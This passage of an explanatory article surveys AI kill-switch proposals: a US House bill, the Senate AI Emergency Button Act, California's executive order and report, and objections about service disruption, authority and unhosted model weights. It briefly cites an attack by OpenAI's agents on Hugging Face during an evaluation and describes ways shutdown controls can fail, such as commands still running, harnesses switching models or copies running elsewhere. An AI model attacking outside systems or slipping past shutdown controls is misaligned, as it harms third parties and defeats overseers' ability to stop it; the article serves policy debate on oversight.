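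A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to court. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days at the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue from the system.

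The bill's wording leaves two gaps. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company could argue that an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during an evaluation didn't count. The printed text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to that attack. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This encourages companies to test their stop controls and repair what they find, but it also seems to excuse a control that first fails during an emergency. The bill requires verification after an order but doesn't require regular drills beforehand, although the department could add them by rule.

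Stopping the model on the provider's servers wouldn't end a command already running on a customer's computer. A harness that automatically switches to another company's model could carry on with the whole task.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. The bill would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States and let the companies decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a fast route that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* still treated both bills as proposals in late October.

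### California

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the subjects they had to consider. These included a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works, and a definition of safety incidents that covers loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack". The independent checks would fill the House bill's gap on testing.

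Newsom's order didn't require companies to install anything, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly.

The resulting report, published on 16 November, recommends letting state officials order an immediate halt. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect at once. Officials could act before a catastrophe, whereas the House bill requires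 a covered incident to have occurred first. Under that bill, a loss of control counts as an incident even if it causes no damage.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Independent auditors would test the models, and the panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself so that companies don't choose their own. A METR employee told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. That pressure could lead an auditor to accept a company's dashboard as proof of a successful drill.

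| Measure | Who could order a stop | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A proposal in late October 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September; a proposal in late October |
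| California recommendations | State officials | Not binding; legislators could introduce bills from 7 December |

### Objections to shutdown mandates

A shutdown can break services that depend on the model. When Paul blocked the Senate bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs. The revenue and computing thresholds in the House bill would exempt most makers of such software, but a hospital could still lose a tool if the model behind it went offline. This is a good argument for also letting a provider suspend one account or disable one capability, so that it can stop a dangerous agent without disconnecting the hospital. The provider may also act sooner, because a false alarm would do less harm. Hospitals and other customers should also rehearse losing the model to find out whether their backup works.

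It is harder to settle who should have the authority to stop an agent. IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should stop a model embedded in business software. The US proposals add the federal government and a state as possible authorities. A vendor may notice the same attack in a hundred accounts, while the customer knows that an agent is halfway through the payroll. Each should be able to stop what it controls without waiting for the other, and their contract should say who must agree before a restart. Under the House bill, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. That could take longer than the attack, so a federal order can't replace a control that an on-call engineer can use immediately.

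A provider also can't stop copies of its model that it doesn't run. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable computers can run it, whether the company published the weights or someone stole them. Jason Rebholz, whose company sells software for tracking agents, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. The House bill directs regulators to consider how a company distributes its weights when they decide whom to cover, but no such rule would let the company stop a copy on someone else's server.

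Mandates on providers can therefore work for models that providers host. Other copies can be controlled by whoever runs the computer and by the owners of the systems the agent tries to use. The customer database can reject an expired or revoked login wherever the model is running, so a company can include an agent on an outside server in its drill and check that the database rejects the agent's login.
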